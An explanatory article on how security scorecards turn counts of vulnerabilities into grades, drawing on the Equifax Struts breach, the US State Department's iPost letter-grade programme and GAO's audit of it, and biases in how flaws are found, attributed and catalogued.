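# Security and safety scorecards built on counted vulnerabilities

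## What a vulnerability scorecard is

A vulnerability scorecard summarises an organisation's security weaknesses as a number or letter grade. A scanning program or human reviewer lists the weaknesses, and a formula gives each one a weight and adds up the weights. The total, usually adjusted for the organisation's size, becomes the grade. Government departments grade their own offices this way, and commercial firms sell similar scores to insurers and to companies checking a supplier before signing a contract. Restaurant and nursing home inspectors use much the same method when they convert counts of violations into letters or stars.

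A single grade is easy to produce and compare, and an executive who cannot interpret a scan report can act on it. But the number of weaknesses in an organisation is not the same as the danger they pose, so how well a scorecard measures danger depends on how well its formula estimates it from the count.

### One flaw and one theft

In March 2017 a US government team that issues security warnings publicised a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many companies use to build web applications. According to *CVE-2017-5638 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the code that handles file uploads mishandled errors, which let a remote attacker put commands in the header of an upload request (the lines that describe the request to the server) and have the server run them.

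Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, was running the faulty version on a website where consumers upload documents to dispute errors in their credit reports. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happened. Two days after the warning, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw, found it on the dispute portal, and used ready-made software to confirm that they could run commands there, but took nothing. On 13 May, in what Equifax officials called a separate incident, attackers entered through the portal and began searching for personal data. They ran about 9,000 database queries over about 76 days before the company noticed, and reached the records of at least 145.5 million people.

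A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use, such as the upload code in this case. To exploit a vulnerability is to use it in an attack, and an exploit is the software or technique for doing so. A breach is a confirmed intrusion or loss of data. GAO notes that there is no single agreed definition of "data breach", which matters when counting breaches.

The word "vulnerability" also has more than one definition. GAO's covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in software. The CVE Program, which catalogues known vulnerabilities, limits the word in its glossary, *Terminology*, to flaws in software, firmware, hardware or service components. Equifax had five weaknesses that fit only the broader definition. Its mailing list for security warnings was out of date, so the notice about Struts never reached the people responsible for installing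 the fix. A digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, which left the company's monitoring device unable to inspect encrypted traffic. Nothing separated the portal's databases from unrelated ones, one store held unencrypted usernames and passwords, and there was no limit on the number of queries. A scorecard that counted only catalogued flaws could have recorded none of these, only the flaw in Struts. Equifax's own scan missed that flaw about a week after it became known.

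### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

The catalogue is called CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and people commonly call a single entry a "CVE". The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that there is one record for each vulnerability. Each record has its own identifier, such as CVE-2017-5638 for the Struts flaw. The identifier lets a scanner maker, a software company and a customer be sure they are discussing the same defect. It also makes large-scale counting practical, since a program can match the software on a machine against the list.

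The identifier alone does not show how severe the flaw is, though organisations authorised by the CVE Program may add risk scores to a record. The industry rates severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Struts flaw in *CVE-2017-5638* (2017) at 9.8 under version 3, which is critical. The same entry gives it 10.0 under the older version 2, which is rated only "high" because that version had no critical band.

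CVSS has several groups of metrics. Base metrics describe a flaw's innate characteristics. Others describe how the threat changes over time (for instance, whether attackers have started using the flaw) and how much the flaw matters in one organisation's environment. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that the database publishes assessments of the base metrics only and provides a calculator for users to assess the rest. When a software maker announces a flaw but withholds the details, the database's staff assume the worst, and they give a flaw with no published details a 10.0.

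A CVSS base score rates the flaw without considering the machine it is on. The Struts flaw scores 9.8 whether it is on a server that leads to millions of credit files or on a spare computer with nothing on it. The maintainers of the National Vulnerability Database state that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

### Likelihood times impact

What risk does mean is fairly uncontroversial. In NIST's *risk*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, most of the definitions make it a function of two things: the harm that an event would cause and the likelihood that the event occurs. The simplest such function is a product:

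risk = likelihood × impact

If a flaw's impact is in dollars and its likelihood is a probability per year, multiplying them gives an expected annual loss. Adding these products for all of an organisation's flaws gives a rough total.

Alder, an invented software company, has the Struts flaw on fifty test machines. The machines hold no real data and aren't connected to the internet or the rest of the company's network. If each machine has a one in a thousand chance of being exploited in a year, and wiping and rebuilding it would cost $2,000, Alder's expected loss is 50 × 0.001 × $2,000, or $100 a year. Birch, an invented retailer, has the same flaw on a single server, but that server faces the internet and holds its customer records. If the chance of exploitation in a year is one in ten and the damage would be $5 million, Birch's expected loss is $500,000 a year. Alder is therefore fifty times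 worse than Birch on a count of flaws, even though Birch's expected loss is five thousand times larger.

The figures are made up, but the ordering doesn't depend on their exact values. Attacks on Alder's machines could be a hundred times more likely and Birch would still be fifty times worse off. The ordering does depend on Alder's test machines being isolated. If a forgotten cable connected one of them to Alder's main network, an intruder could reach other machines and do more than $2,000 of damage. The Equifax theft grew in roughly this way. The dispute portal had three associated databases, and the attackers used the unencrypted passwords to get into 48 more. The impact of a flaw includes everything an attacker can reach from it, which a count of flaws doesn't measure.

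The likelihood of exploitation is just as uneven. Under one of the NIST definitions, it depends on how easy the exploit is and how often attackers go after the target. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study in which only 5% of vulnerabilities had ever been observed in use by attackers. It also reports that in December 2024 the CVE list held about 260,000 entries, while the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held 1,228, or about 0.5%. The second share is smaller partly because CISA lists only flaws that matter to US government systems or critical infrastructure and that have a remedy. Both percentages are lower bounds, since attackers may use flaws without being detected. Even so, a scorecard that gives every flaw the same weight will mostly count flaws that no one has observed attackers using.

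Mell and Spring also cite a figure that companies fix about 16% of their vulnerabilities in a month. They point out that this would be more than enough if it included the dangerous 5%, but nobody has had the measurements to tell whether it does.

Counting vulnerabilities can still be reasonable, because a long backlog of unfixed flaws may be a symptom of poor maintenance. An organisation that maintains its systems poorly is probably more likely to leave the one important flaw open too. The count would then be a proxy for diligence, even if not every flaw adds to the danger. This may well be right, but only records of actual breaches can show whether the correlation exists.

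### From detection to response

Most scorecards that count defects follow the same seven steps, though some skip one or merge two. Alder and Birch can again serve as an example, assuming each has 100 hosts (computers connected to a network) and the scorecard uses CVSS scores as weights, with an A for a result below 1 and an F for anything above 4.

| Step | What happens | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
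| Detect | A scanner or reviewer finds flaws | 50 flaws | 1 flaw |
| Attribute | Someone assigns each flaw to an organisation | 50 to Alder | 1 to Birch |
| Weight | Each flaw gets a number for its seriousness | 9.8 each | 9.8 |
| Sum | The formula adds the weights into a raw score | 490 | 9.8 |
| Normalise | The formula divides by the number of hosts | 4.9 | 0.098 |
| Grade | Cut-off points turn the result into a letter | F | A |
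| Respond | The organisation acts on the letter | Patches the test machines | Does nothing |

An organisation with N hosts and flaws of weight w₁ to wₙ gets a normalised score of (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / N. Dividing by N is meant to be fair to large organisations, which have more of everything, including flaws. But it also means that a very dangerous server adds less to the score when the organisation has more harmless machines. If Birch bought another hundred clean laptops, its score would halve, though its customer records would be just as exposed.

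Likelihood and impact can enter this calculation only through the weights. A CVSS base score accounts for some of both, since it reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit and what it does to the affected component, but it doesn't account for which machine the flaw is on. A designer could multiply each weight by the machine's exposure and the value of its data, and the grades of Alder and Birch would then probably swap. But somebody would have to collect that information for every host, which is far more work than running a scanner.

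Errors in the early steps carry through to the letter grade. If the scanner misses Birch's server, as Equifax's missed the portal, later calculations cannot correct the omission. Attribution is difficult because organisations rent servers from cloud providers, buy subsidiaries and forget old websites. A flaw attributed to the wrong organisation distorts both that organisation's score and the real owner's. An organisation may respond to its grade by fixing the flaw, switching off the machine, disputing the finding, or deciding that the grade is good enough, and each response affects the next grade and the risk differently.

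### Who does the looking

Scorecards differ a good deal according to who gathers the findings and how much they can see.

In an internal scan, an organisation runs tools on its own network with full access to log in to machines, list their software and check their settings. The US State Department used a system of this kind, iPost, to give its embassies and offices letter grades. In principle, an internal scan can examine all of Alder's test machines and Birch's server, and the owner knows or can find out what each machine is for.

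Rating firms assess organisations from outside, usually without their help. BitSight, one of the best known, scores them on a scale from 250 to 900. According to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026), the firms collect publicly observable data, such as exposed services, mail settings, encryption settings and public web pages, run checks on it, and combine the results with a secret formula. A company that has never installed a certain kind of mail protection cannot fail the checks on how well that protection is configured, so two companies' scores may rest on different sets of checks.

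A scan from outside has the advantage of leaving out the harmless flaws on Alder's isolated machines, which are invisible from the internet, while having at least a chance of finding the dangerous one on Birch's server, which is visible. The people who found the Struts flaw at Equifax were also scanning from outside. An outside scan can show exposure, but it misses most of what determines impact, such as Equifax's missing barriers between databases, its stored passwords, and the expired certificate on its monitoring device.

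Expert report cards rely on judgement. Reviewers read an organisation's policies, ask it questions, and grade its practices against criteria. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, a panel of specialists grades AI companies. Reviewers don't count defects, so there is no total to report or to divide by the number of hosts. A good reviewer could have asked Equifax who was on its mailing list for security warnings, which scanners don't check. However, another panel might have graded the same answers differently, whereas running the same scanner twice on an unchanged network should give largely the same results.

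### Two questions about any grade

People who defend scorecards often say that they work, which can mean that a grade changes what an organisation does or that the change lowers its risk. A grade can do the first while barely doing the second. After getting an F, Alder patches all fifty test machines, its score drops from 4.9 to zero, and it earns an A. The grade has succeeded in changing Alder's behaviour, but the patching has cut its expected loss by only $100 a year. Birch had an A from the start, so its grade gave it no reason to touch its server.

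Changes in behaviour and changes in risk also require different evidence. Patch records from before and after the grading began, ideally compared with those of similar organisations that received no grades, can show whether behaviour changed. It is harder to establish whether risk fell, because that takes data on breaches, or at least on successful attacks. Breaches are rare in any one organisation and may go unnoticed for months, as the one at Equifax did. A falling score cannot replace this data, because reporting it as falling risk assumes that a lower score means lower risk.

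According to GAO's audit *Information Security* (2011), the State Department's iPost programme improved security by motivating officials to fix vulnerabilities and giving the department fuller and more timely information about them. But the department could not demonstrate how far iPost's scores took account of threat, impact or likelihood in its own network, and its officials acknowledged that they had not fully considered those factors when they set the scores.

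## The US State Department's daily letter grades

iPost grew out of a bad report card. In 2002 Congress began giving cabinet departments letter grades under a new law, the Federal Information Security Management Act, and in the first five years the State Department collected four Fs and a D-. The department recounts this in its written reply to GAO's 2011 audit. The F fell on technical managers in Washington, while many of the problems behind it were on computers that only local staff around the world could fix. State wanted a grade that would land on those staff.

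The written security assessments that federal rules required every three years were also too slow to keep up with State's network. State counted 150 to 200 significant software changes a week, or about 24,000 over three years, and concluded that an assessment was out of date before anyone could put it in a binder. According to the same reply, scoring had already cut measured risk at the US Agency for International Development by two-thirds in six months of 2003. State began grading its own offices in July 2008, under its chief information security officer, John Streufert.

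### Ten ways to earn points

The programme covered the department's worldwide unclassified network, OpenNet, and used three main tools. A scanner probed each Windows computer over the network. Microsoft's Systems Management Server (SMS) used an agent, a small program on each computer, to report the machine's software and patches. Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users and computers, supplied the age of passwords. iPost used this data to calculate ten component scores, with more points meaning more risk. GAO describes the rules as of August 2010.

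| Component | What earns points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Each known flaw the scanner detects | 0.01 to 10, based on CVSS |
| Patch | Each missing or incomplete patch | Low 3, medium 6, high 9, critical 10 |
| Security compliance | Each required setting that fails a check | 0.43 to 0.9 |
| Anti-virus | Out-of-date virus definitions | 6 a day after a 6-day grace period |
| Standard software | Each missing or unapproved version of a standard program | 5 |
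| User accounts | Passwords older than 60 days | 1 a day; 200 if there is no record of a reset |
| Computer accounts | Passwords older than 35 days | 1 a day |
| SMS reporting | An agent that fails to report properly | 100, plus 10 for each day since its last correct report |
| Vulnerability reporting | No vulnerability scan for 15 days | 5, plus 1 for every further 7 days |
| Security compliance reporting | No settings scan for 30 days | 5, plus 1 for every further 15 days |

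State officials told the auditors that they had started with what their existing tools could monitor, because they could use that immediately. The programme's documentation describes each component as an area of risk for which measurements were readily available.

For the vulnerability component, State began with the CVSS base score but didn't use it unchanged. If it had simply added up the scores, two flaws rated 4 would have looked as bad as one rated 8, which the department considered far more dangerous. It therefore cubed each score and divided by 100:

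points = (CVSS score)³ / 100

A flaw rated 10 still counts for 10 points, but an 8 counts for 5.12 and a 4 for only 0.64, so it takes eight 4s to equal one 8. This sensibly keeps minor flaws from outweighing serious ones, but it doesn't address the problem of Alder and Birch. CVSS's environmental metrics could have helped with that, but GAO found that State had not used them.

Suppose a laptop in a hypothetical embassy lacks one critical patch (10 points), and the scanner separately detects the flaw that the patch would fix, which has a CVSS score of 10 (another 10 points). Its virus definitions are three days past the grace period (18 points), and it has an unapproved version of one standard program (5 points). The laptop scores 43. A second computer is fully patched, but its SMS agent stopped reporting ten days ago. The grace period for agents ranged from 5 to 30 days depending on the error.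 If the shortest one applies, this computer scores 100 + 10 × 10, or 200, which is as much as the patch component would add for twenty missing critical patches.

There is a case for such a heavy penalty. SMS supplies the data on patches, virus definitions and standard software, so when an agent stops reporting, three of the ten components have no fresh data. Without a penalty, a broken agent would be the easiest way to get a good score.

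But State added few points for a missed scan. A host that the scanner hadn't reached for 15 days got 5 points, and it took 50 days to get 10, the same as for one missing critical patch. iPost kept a missed host's old results for a while, then deleted them and counted only the missed scan. A computer with 60 points of detected flaws could therefore improve its score a good deal by dropping out of the scanner's range, deliberately or not, as long as its agent kept reporting.

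### From points to a letter

iPost added up the points at each site, typically an embassy or a domestic office, and divided by the number of hosts. Suppose the invented embassy has 100 hosts: the laptop with 43 points, five computers with broken agents at 200 points each, and 94 others with 6 points each for minor settings. The raw score is 1,607 and the average is 16.07. If the administrator repairs the five agents and finds nothing else wrong with those machines, the average falls to 6.07. If she fixes everything on the laptop instead, it falls to 15.64. Anyone working for the score will start with the agents, even though the laptop has the only critical flaw that anyone knows about.

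A sample iPost report that GAO reproduces shows how little of a site's score could come from known flaws. The site ranked 181st of 464, with a raw score of 14,151.6 and an average of 24.3 per host, which implies about 582 hosts. Detected vulnerabilities contributed 3.3 points to the average, and missing patches contributed nothing. The largest single contribution, 7.9 points, came from settings that failed a check. The three components for missing reports and scans together contributed 8.1 points, about a third of the total. The printed components add up to 24.8, slightly more than the stated average.

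State at first gave an A+ to any site that averaged 40 points or less per host, with a graduated scale down to F. An average of 40 points is equivalent to four flaws with the maximum CVSS score on every computer, which the department called "hardly laudable". It defended the low standard by saying that nobody would have seen any progress if every office had started with a D or an F. It also graded on a curve, with about as many As as Fs and more Cs than either.

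The grades went to people who could apply pressure. In *Federal Information Security*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Streufert (2010) says the department recalculated the most important problems to fix each day and gave senior managers a letter grade each month. In *Chief of the Year*, a profile in Government Executive magazine, he adds that ambassadors knew their rank in the whole department and in their region. Offices could see each other's performance, and a Department of Homeland Security official credited the programme's success to the natural wish to compete.

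Sites that stayed at C- or below for three months in a row were supposed to get a warning letter. GAO found that 62 of 483 sites received one between April 2009 and March 2010. Another six should have received one but didn't, and 33 of the sites that had a first warning should have had at least one more.

### A 90% fall, measured in points

The programme became well known for its results. In May 2009, Streufert told Congress in *Cybersecurity* (2009) that measured risk had fallen since the previous July by nearly 80% at overseas sites and 55% at domestic ones. By the end of July 2009, the falls had reached nearly 90% and 89%, respectively. About two-thirds of the risk points were at domestic sites when the programme began, so the department's total had fallen by roughly 63% by May and 89% by July.

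Domestic offices therefore cut their remaining points by about three-quarters in under three months. Neither testimony includes an explanation. The offices may have fixed a few flaws that were on nearly every machine. But the figures would look the same if the programme had changed what it counted, and it may have, since the May figures were for its pilot components and the pilot ended that April.

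Streufert later called the result "a factor-of-10 reduction of risk", in FedTech's *State Department Keeps an Eye Out for Cyberthreats* (2012). The testimony supports only the narrower claim that State's points fell by a factor of about ten. In the invented embassy, repairing five agents removed 62% of the points without fixing any flaws. According to FedTech, security officials could also raise a problem's weight when they became more worried about it, so that managers would pay attention to it. This is a good way to steer people, but it makes totals hard to compare from year to year.

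There was also no control group of ungraded offices, so State's accounts cannot separate the effect of the grades from that of anything else that happened in the same twelve months, such as new computers or patches that headquarters installed centrally. The scanning may have mattered more than the grading. Many administrators had never had a list of their machines' flaws before, and some would probably have worked through it without being graded.

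Even so, much of the fall probably came from real repairs. GAO, which was otherwise critical, concluded that officials were finding and fixing flaws on Windows computers faster than before iPost. Nextgov's *State defends security system against GAO* (2011) also reports Streufert's claim that the department cut the cost of certifying systems under the federal security law by more than 60%, a saving that doesn't depend on whether the points track risk.

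Recorded attacks rose steeply during the steep fall in points. The department's reply to GAO lists 2,104 attack incidents in 2008 and more than 3,000 in the first half of 2010 alone, nearly three times the earlier rate. The share involving malicious software rose from 39% to 84%. These figures count service tickets that staff opened after offices reported something, so they include failed attacks and would rise if attackers tried harder or staff became better at noticing attacks. They don't show that the grades failed, but an ambassador could not have told from the points alone whether the fall in points or the rise in reported attacks mattered more for the embassy's safety.

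### The Google attacks and the harder scale

The best evidence that iPost changed behaviour is how quickly the State Department installed one patch. In January 2010 the public learned of attacks on Google that had exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer, and State had to get Microsoft's fix onto 94,200 workstations in 24 time zones. It gave the missing patch a "special threat designation" instead of a score on the usual scale of 0 to 10. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), 85% of the department's computers had the fix within six days.

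This is more informative than the annual total because the fix and the deadline are specific, and installing a patch changes the machine. If the 85% refers to those 94,200 workstations, about 80,000 of them got the patch in under a week. That rate is far higher than Mell and Spring's figure for companies, about 16% of vulnerabilities fixed in a month, but the comparison is unfair because the 16% covers all kinds of flaws and this one was in the news. The magazine quotes Streufert as saying that almost no private organisation could match the speed, but it gives no figures for how fast others installed the same patch.

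State also got this result by overriding its formula, which would have given the missing patch at most 10 points, the same as any other critical patch. People following the news of the attacks knew that this one was urgent, and they used the scorecard to tell some 400 computer management organisations. iPost seems to have worked very well as a way of sending instructions, which is different from working out by formula which flaws are dangerous.

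By late 2009, so many offices had As and Bs that the grades no longer distinguished among them, so State decided to make each grade three times harder to earn, in six equal steps during 2010. If the A+ threshold moved in proportion, it fell from 40 points per host to about 13. The site in the sample report, at 24.3, would have had an A+ under the first scale and a lower grade under the last, without any change to its computers. The harder scale gave successful offices a reason to keep working, but it also meant that an A from 2009 was not equivalent to an A from 2011.

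According to the department's reply, total measured risk had fallen by 93% by July 2010, when the change in standards was only partly complete. The remaining risk had dropped from 11% of the original points to 7%, a reduction of about a third. There is again no comparison group, so another year of patching could have contributed as much to the extra fall as the stricter grading did.

### What officials did with the grades

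GAO surveyed officials at 73 sites and got 40 completed questionnaires. It warned that the sample was not representative. Fourteen respondents looked at iPost at least once a day, and another 17 at least once a week. Of the 20 who had changed how they rolled out patches, 16 said iPost had influenced the change.

They found the detailed scores more useful than the letter grade. When the auditors asked what helped them decide which flaws to fix first, 32 of the 40 called the score for each vulnerability very or moderately helpful, while 24 said the same of the site's letter grade and 22 of its rank among other sites. Fourteen found the letter only slightly helpful or no help at all. This makes sense, because a grade for the whole site doesn't help an administrator choose between two patches. The letter was meant to get the administrator, or the ambassador, to care about the list of flaws.

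In an interview separate from the survey, one official told GAO that the grades helped him decide whether to fix the flaws listed in iPost at all. If he had less than an A, he fixed them, and otherwise he could turn to other work. This is a reasonable way to divide up a busy week, and probably a common one, but it means that serious flaws can go unfixed at a site with an A. In a site with 200 hosts, a server with one maximum-severity flaw and a missing critical patch adds 20 points to the raw score and 0.1 to the average. That will rarely bring a site's grade below an A, even if the server holds the site's most sensitive files.

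### Computers the score did not reach

iPost scored only Windows computers. OpenNet also had about 5,000 routers and switches, along with firewalls, databases, mainframes and machines with other operating systems, and a flaw in any of these could expose the Windows computers connected to them. Nor did the score cover physical protection, staff vetting or plans for emergencies. State's officials explained that Windows machines were the majority and the easiest to measure, and that they wanted to show success before adding the rest.

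Even the Windows computers often went unscanned. Streufert had told Congress in March 2010 that the programme scanned every computer and server on eight factors at least every 36 hours. Vulnerability scans were due every seven days, according to iPost's documentation. GAO checked 120 of these weekly scans, at 15 sites over eight weeks that summer. Only 7% reached every Windows host at the site, just over half reached between 80% and 99%, and more than a quarter reached less than 40%. Ten of the 15 sites had at least one week in which the scanner checked none of their machines. Some computers were switched off, some had addresses outside the scan's range, and on others the scanner lacked the necessary permissions.

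A site could look better than it was because the scanner had missed flaws, but a slow connection could also make it look worse. Scan results took up to three days to reach iPost from some parts of the world, and at six of the 15 sites numerous hosts were given penalty points for missing scans that had in fact taken place.

The number of hosts, on which every average depended, was also uncertain. Reports for the entire department gave totals ranging from about 84,000 to 121,000. If the department had 2.4 million points, the average would be 28.6 with 84,000 hosts and 19.8 with 121,000, about 31% lower without any repairs. This is the largest possible effect, since the points of hosts missing from a report may be missing too, in which case the average would change less.

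An error of this size matters a lot for a grade but little for the headline claim. If the department's average had fallen by 89% while the host count rose from the bottom of that range to the top, the underlying total would still have fallen by about 84%. A bigger concern is that State had not tested whether iPost's scoring programs followed the written method, and its documents were inconsistent about what that method was. For a failed security setting, one screen listed a range of 0.43 to 0.9 points, another listed 0.862 to 4.31, and the official guide listed 0.006 to 0.8. This component contributed more to the score in the sample report than any other.

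### Three ways to lower a score without lowering risk

GAO warned the department not to assume that a lower score meant less risk. It gave three reasons why scores could fall even if risk did not, all of which stemmed from attempts to make the scoring fair.

State adjusted, or "curved", scores to avoid penalising sites for things outside their control. For example, when it brought in a scanner from a new vendor that scored groups of vulnerabilities differently, it curved the results. State also granted exceptions when local staff could not fix a problem, moving the problem's points to the unit that could. When responsibility for computers at an overseas office passed to a domestic one, State reassigned the points to the domestic office.

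A hypothetical embassy with 100 hosts and 3,000 points averages 30 points per host. Three changes could each lower that average without making any computer harder to attack. A curve that takes a quarter off every score would lower it to 22.5. An exception that moves 800 points to headquarters would lower it to 22. Reassigning the ten worst hosts, with 100 points each, to another unit would leave 2,000 points on 90 hosts, an average of 22.2. If that unit has several thousand hosts, its own average will barely rise.

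State's reply describes a real exception, in which headquarters required embassies to run an administrative program that depended on a version of Java two generations out of date. The scanner added risk points to the embassies' scores for the old Java. Their security managers objected that they had no power to update a headquarters program, and on 28 March 2009 State moved the points to the executive in charge of developing the software. This was a good decision, because a penalty only works on someone who can fix the problem. But State made the change in the middle of the year for which it later claimed that overseas scores fell by nearly 90%, so part of that fall came from moving points to someone else. How large a part is unclear, because the reply gives a figure of 250 points without explaining whether that is a total or an average. A total of 250 would be trivial, since the one site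 in the sample report had more than 14,000.

If the moved points stay in the department's total, exceptions and reassignments should leave that total unchanged and do more damage to comparisons between offices than to the overall 89%. State's reply gives some reason to doubt that they stay, because in reporting the later fall to 93% it mentions subtracting problems that local managers could not repair. GAO also found that some exceptions had run for a year or more without a written plan for fixing the weakness, so a problem could leave an embassy's grade and remain unsolved elsewhere.

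### State's reply

The department agreed with two of the audit's seven recommendations, partly agreed with two and rejected three. It argued that covering every area of security was impossible, and that more documentation was of "questionable value" on a network that changed so quickly. GAO answered that it had never asked for complete coverage. It objected that State presented the score as a measure of risk even though the score left out whole classes of equipment and State could not show how it had considered threats and their impact.

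State has the stronger argument on starting small. A working score for Windows computers alone was more useful than waiting for a complete one, and three-year-old binders were a poor alternative. Its position on documentation is weaker. Without written and tested rules, nobody outside the programme could check the 89% figure, which was the main reason other organisations wanted to copy the programme.

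At least 40 organisations asked for the iPost software, which State gave away. The Department of Homeland Security based part of its own design for scoring agencies on iPost, and that approach later led to a government-wide score called AWARE. Streufert moved to Homeland Security in early 2012 to run its cybersecurity division.

By 2015 State had carried out two of the recommendations. It had produced a report identifying sites with low grades that needed help and written a strategy for continuous monitoring. GAO closed the other five as not implemented, including the one on checking iPost's data for accuracy. State had said, for instance, that it checked daily that scans were running on schedule, but it never gave the auditors enough evidence to confirm this. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that the department had documented a programme for managing cybersecurity risk but still had not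 fully implemented the parts that identify and monitor risk.

### Break-ins before and after the grades

In November 2014, six years after the grading began, the State Department temporarily shut down its unclassified email system because of an intrusion. A single break-in is weak evidence of whether iPost worked.

Suppose the department had a 40% chance of a serious intrusion each year without grades and a 20% chance with them. Over six years, the chance of at least one would be about 95% without grades and 74% with them. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a large, busy target will probably suffer an intrusion even if its scorecard halves the yearly risk. The 2014 intrusion does show that falling points had not made the department safe, though nobody at State claimed that they had.

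How attackers got in would be more informative than the fact that they did. If they used an old flaw on a computer that iPost had scanned and scored, then either the grade gave the flaw too little weight or local staff ignored it. If they came through a router, the problem was that iPost didn't cover routers. And if they used a flaw that nobody had catalogued yet, a count of known vulnerabilities could not have revealed it. State suffered an attack of this last kind before it had grades. Redmond Channel Partner's *State Department Got Mail and Hackers* (2007) describes a break-in through a flaw in Microsoft's software that no available patch would have stopped, because Microsoft didn't release one until about eight weeks later. The department noticed the break-in at once, but its investigation found others at its Washington headquarters and at offices in eastern Asia.

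The State Department had the data for a better test of its grades than any one intrusion. It had incident tickets from 260 overseas posts and 150 domestic organisations, and monthly grades for its offices. Comparing the two would have shown whether offices with Fs reported more successful attacks than offices with As, although careful offices may also be better at noticing and reporting attacks. Neither Streufert's testimony nor the department's reply to the auditors includes such a comparison.

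## Which vulnerabilities get found and counted

The State Department's scores depended on which computers its scanner reached in a given week. Every count of vulnerabilities has this problem in some form. To be counted, a flaw must have been discovered, a catalogue must usually list it, the scanner must have a check for it, and the scan must reach the affected machine. A miss at any of these stages lowers the count without making anyone safer.

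### Scanners and agents

A network scanner sends messages to every address in a range and examines the replies. Unless it has a password for a machine, it has to infer the software from those replies, often from a version number. The scanner misses laptops that are switched off or at somebody's home, and any machine whose address is outside the range.

Scanners also produce false positives, reports of flaws that a machine doesn't have. Linux distributors, for instance, often fix a flaw in an old version of a program without changing its main version number. A scanner that relies on that number will keep reporting the flaw after the fix.

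The alternative is an agent on each machine, like the one State used to track patches, which can report even from a laptop in a hotel room. But somebody has to install it and notice if it stops reporting, and many routers, printers and medical devices cannot run one. A list of machines with agents will also omit a server that a department bought without telling anyone. A network scan may find that server if its address is in the scanned range, so using both methods and comparing the two lists is worthwhile.

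### Whose server is it?

Rating firms count a company's flaws from outside, without passwords or a list of its machines, so they first have to work out which internet addresses belong to it. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how BitSight did this for data it collected in 2015. A researcher started from the company's main web domain, searched news reports and financial filings for subsidiaries, and looked up the addresses allocated to each of them in internet registries and routing data. A second researcher checked the result. BitSight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses this way, 42% of all addresses in the older IPv4 system, and could observe nearly 37,000 organisations.

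Even a careful procedure like this goes wrong where addresses don't stay with one owner. When a retailer gives up a rented cloud server, the provider may assign its address to another customer. Many offices also put all their computers behind a single public address, so an outsider cannot tell them apart. Edwards and colleagues had this problem when they counted infections by botnets, which are groups of computers that a criminal controls remotely. They counted one "infection day" for each infected address on each day, so forty infected laptops sharing an address for a day would add one to the count instead of forty. For this reason, they call their figures a lower bound. The method can also overcount, since one infected laptop that gets three public addresses in a day would count three times.

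Because a few organisations account for a very large share of security incidents, assigning one badly infected network to the wrong company can change that company's whole assessment. Checking by hand also becomes harder as the number of rated companies grows. *The Evolution of CyberSecurity Risk Ratings*, a set of slides from BitSight's competitor SecurityScorecard, puts that number at more than a million. It describes attribution as a probabilistic process in which each signal supplies an estimate and an error, and the firm combines signals until it is confident enough to draw a conclusion.

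Companies can see their own scorecard for free and dispute mistakes. These disputes probably correct wrong inclusions much better than omissions. A company that finds a stranger's vulnerable server on its scorecard will complain, but it has little reason to point out that one of its own is missing.

### How a better team gets a worse count

Leaving false positives aside, three quantities determine how many flaws a scan reports:

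count = D × s × r

D is the actual number of flaws, s is the share of those flaws that are on scanned machines, and r, the detection rate, is the share of flaws on scanned machines that the scan detects. Elm and Fir are two invented hospitals.

| | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| True flaws (D) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share examined (s) | 95% | 50% |
| Detection rate (r) | 90% | 60% |
| Count | 342 | 300 |

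Fir has two and a half times as many flaws as Elm, but its report lists fewer. Suppose Fir then hires a better security team, which fixes 300 flaws and raises both the share examined and the detection rate to 90%. The next report lists 700 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 567 flaws. Fir's count has risen by 89% even though it now has 30% fewer flaws. A manager who sees only the counts will think the new team is making things worse.

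If s and r are known, dividing the reported count by both gives the true number. For Fir's first report, that is 300 / (0.5 × 0.6), or 1,000. With a complete inventory, it is fairly easy to establish what share of machines a scan examines. But s is the share of all flaws that are on those machines, which is probably lower, because the machines nobody scans are likely to be the ones nobody patches. The detection rate, r, is harder to establish because nobody has a list of the flaws the scanner missed.

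### Who looks, who publishes and who splits the entries

Scanners mostly check for flaws that are already public, so the detection rate also depends on what researchers have discovered and published. In 2013 Steve Christey, who worked on CVE, and Brian Martin, who worked on a rival database, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference about what goes wrong when people treat these catalogues as measurements. The talk, *Buying Into the Bias*, describes four kinds of bias.

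Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine and which sources a database has the staff to monitor. In August 2008, a single researcher with a crude but effective method caused a spike in reported symlink flaws, in which an attacker plants a link that tricks a program into accessing the wrong file. The spike stood out in ten years of data, although software had not suddenly become worse that month.

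Publication bias arises because researchers and vendors choose which flaws to reveal. A prominent researcher who found flaws in industrial control systems stopped publishing the details to give his new business a competitive advantage. Flaws he found after that would still be in the equipment but would not be counted in later totals.

Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for differences in how databases split or merge entries. One database may give ten related flaws a single identifier, while another gives each its own. Vendors may also announce one flaw several times because several products contain the same faulty component. Christey and Martin consider abstraction bias the most common source of errors in analysis, since few people who use the data know that the unit of counting varies.

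Their last category, measurement bias, covers mistakes in judging a flaw. Researchers may exaggerate the severity of what they found, vendors may play it down, and databases may omit an affected version of the product when an announcement is incomplete.

They object most strongly to using the counts to compare the security of competing products, because a company that doesn't look for flaws in its own product would report far fewer than one that does. According to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), an update to Google's Chrome browser in July 2026 fixed 433 flaws, about forty times as many as the 11 fixed in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google had found 401 of the 433 itself, using AI tools in which it had invested heavily.

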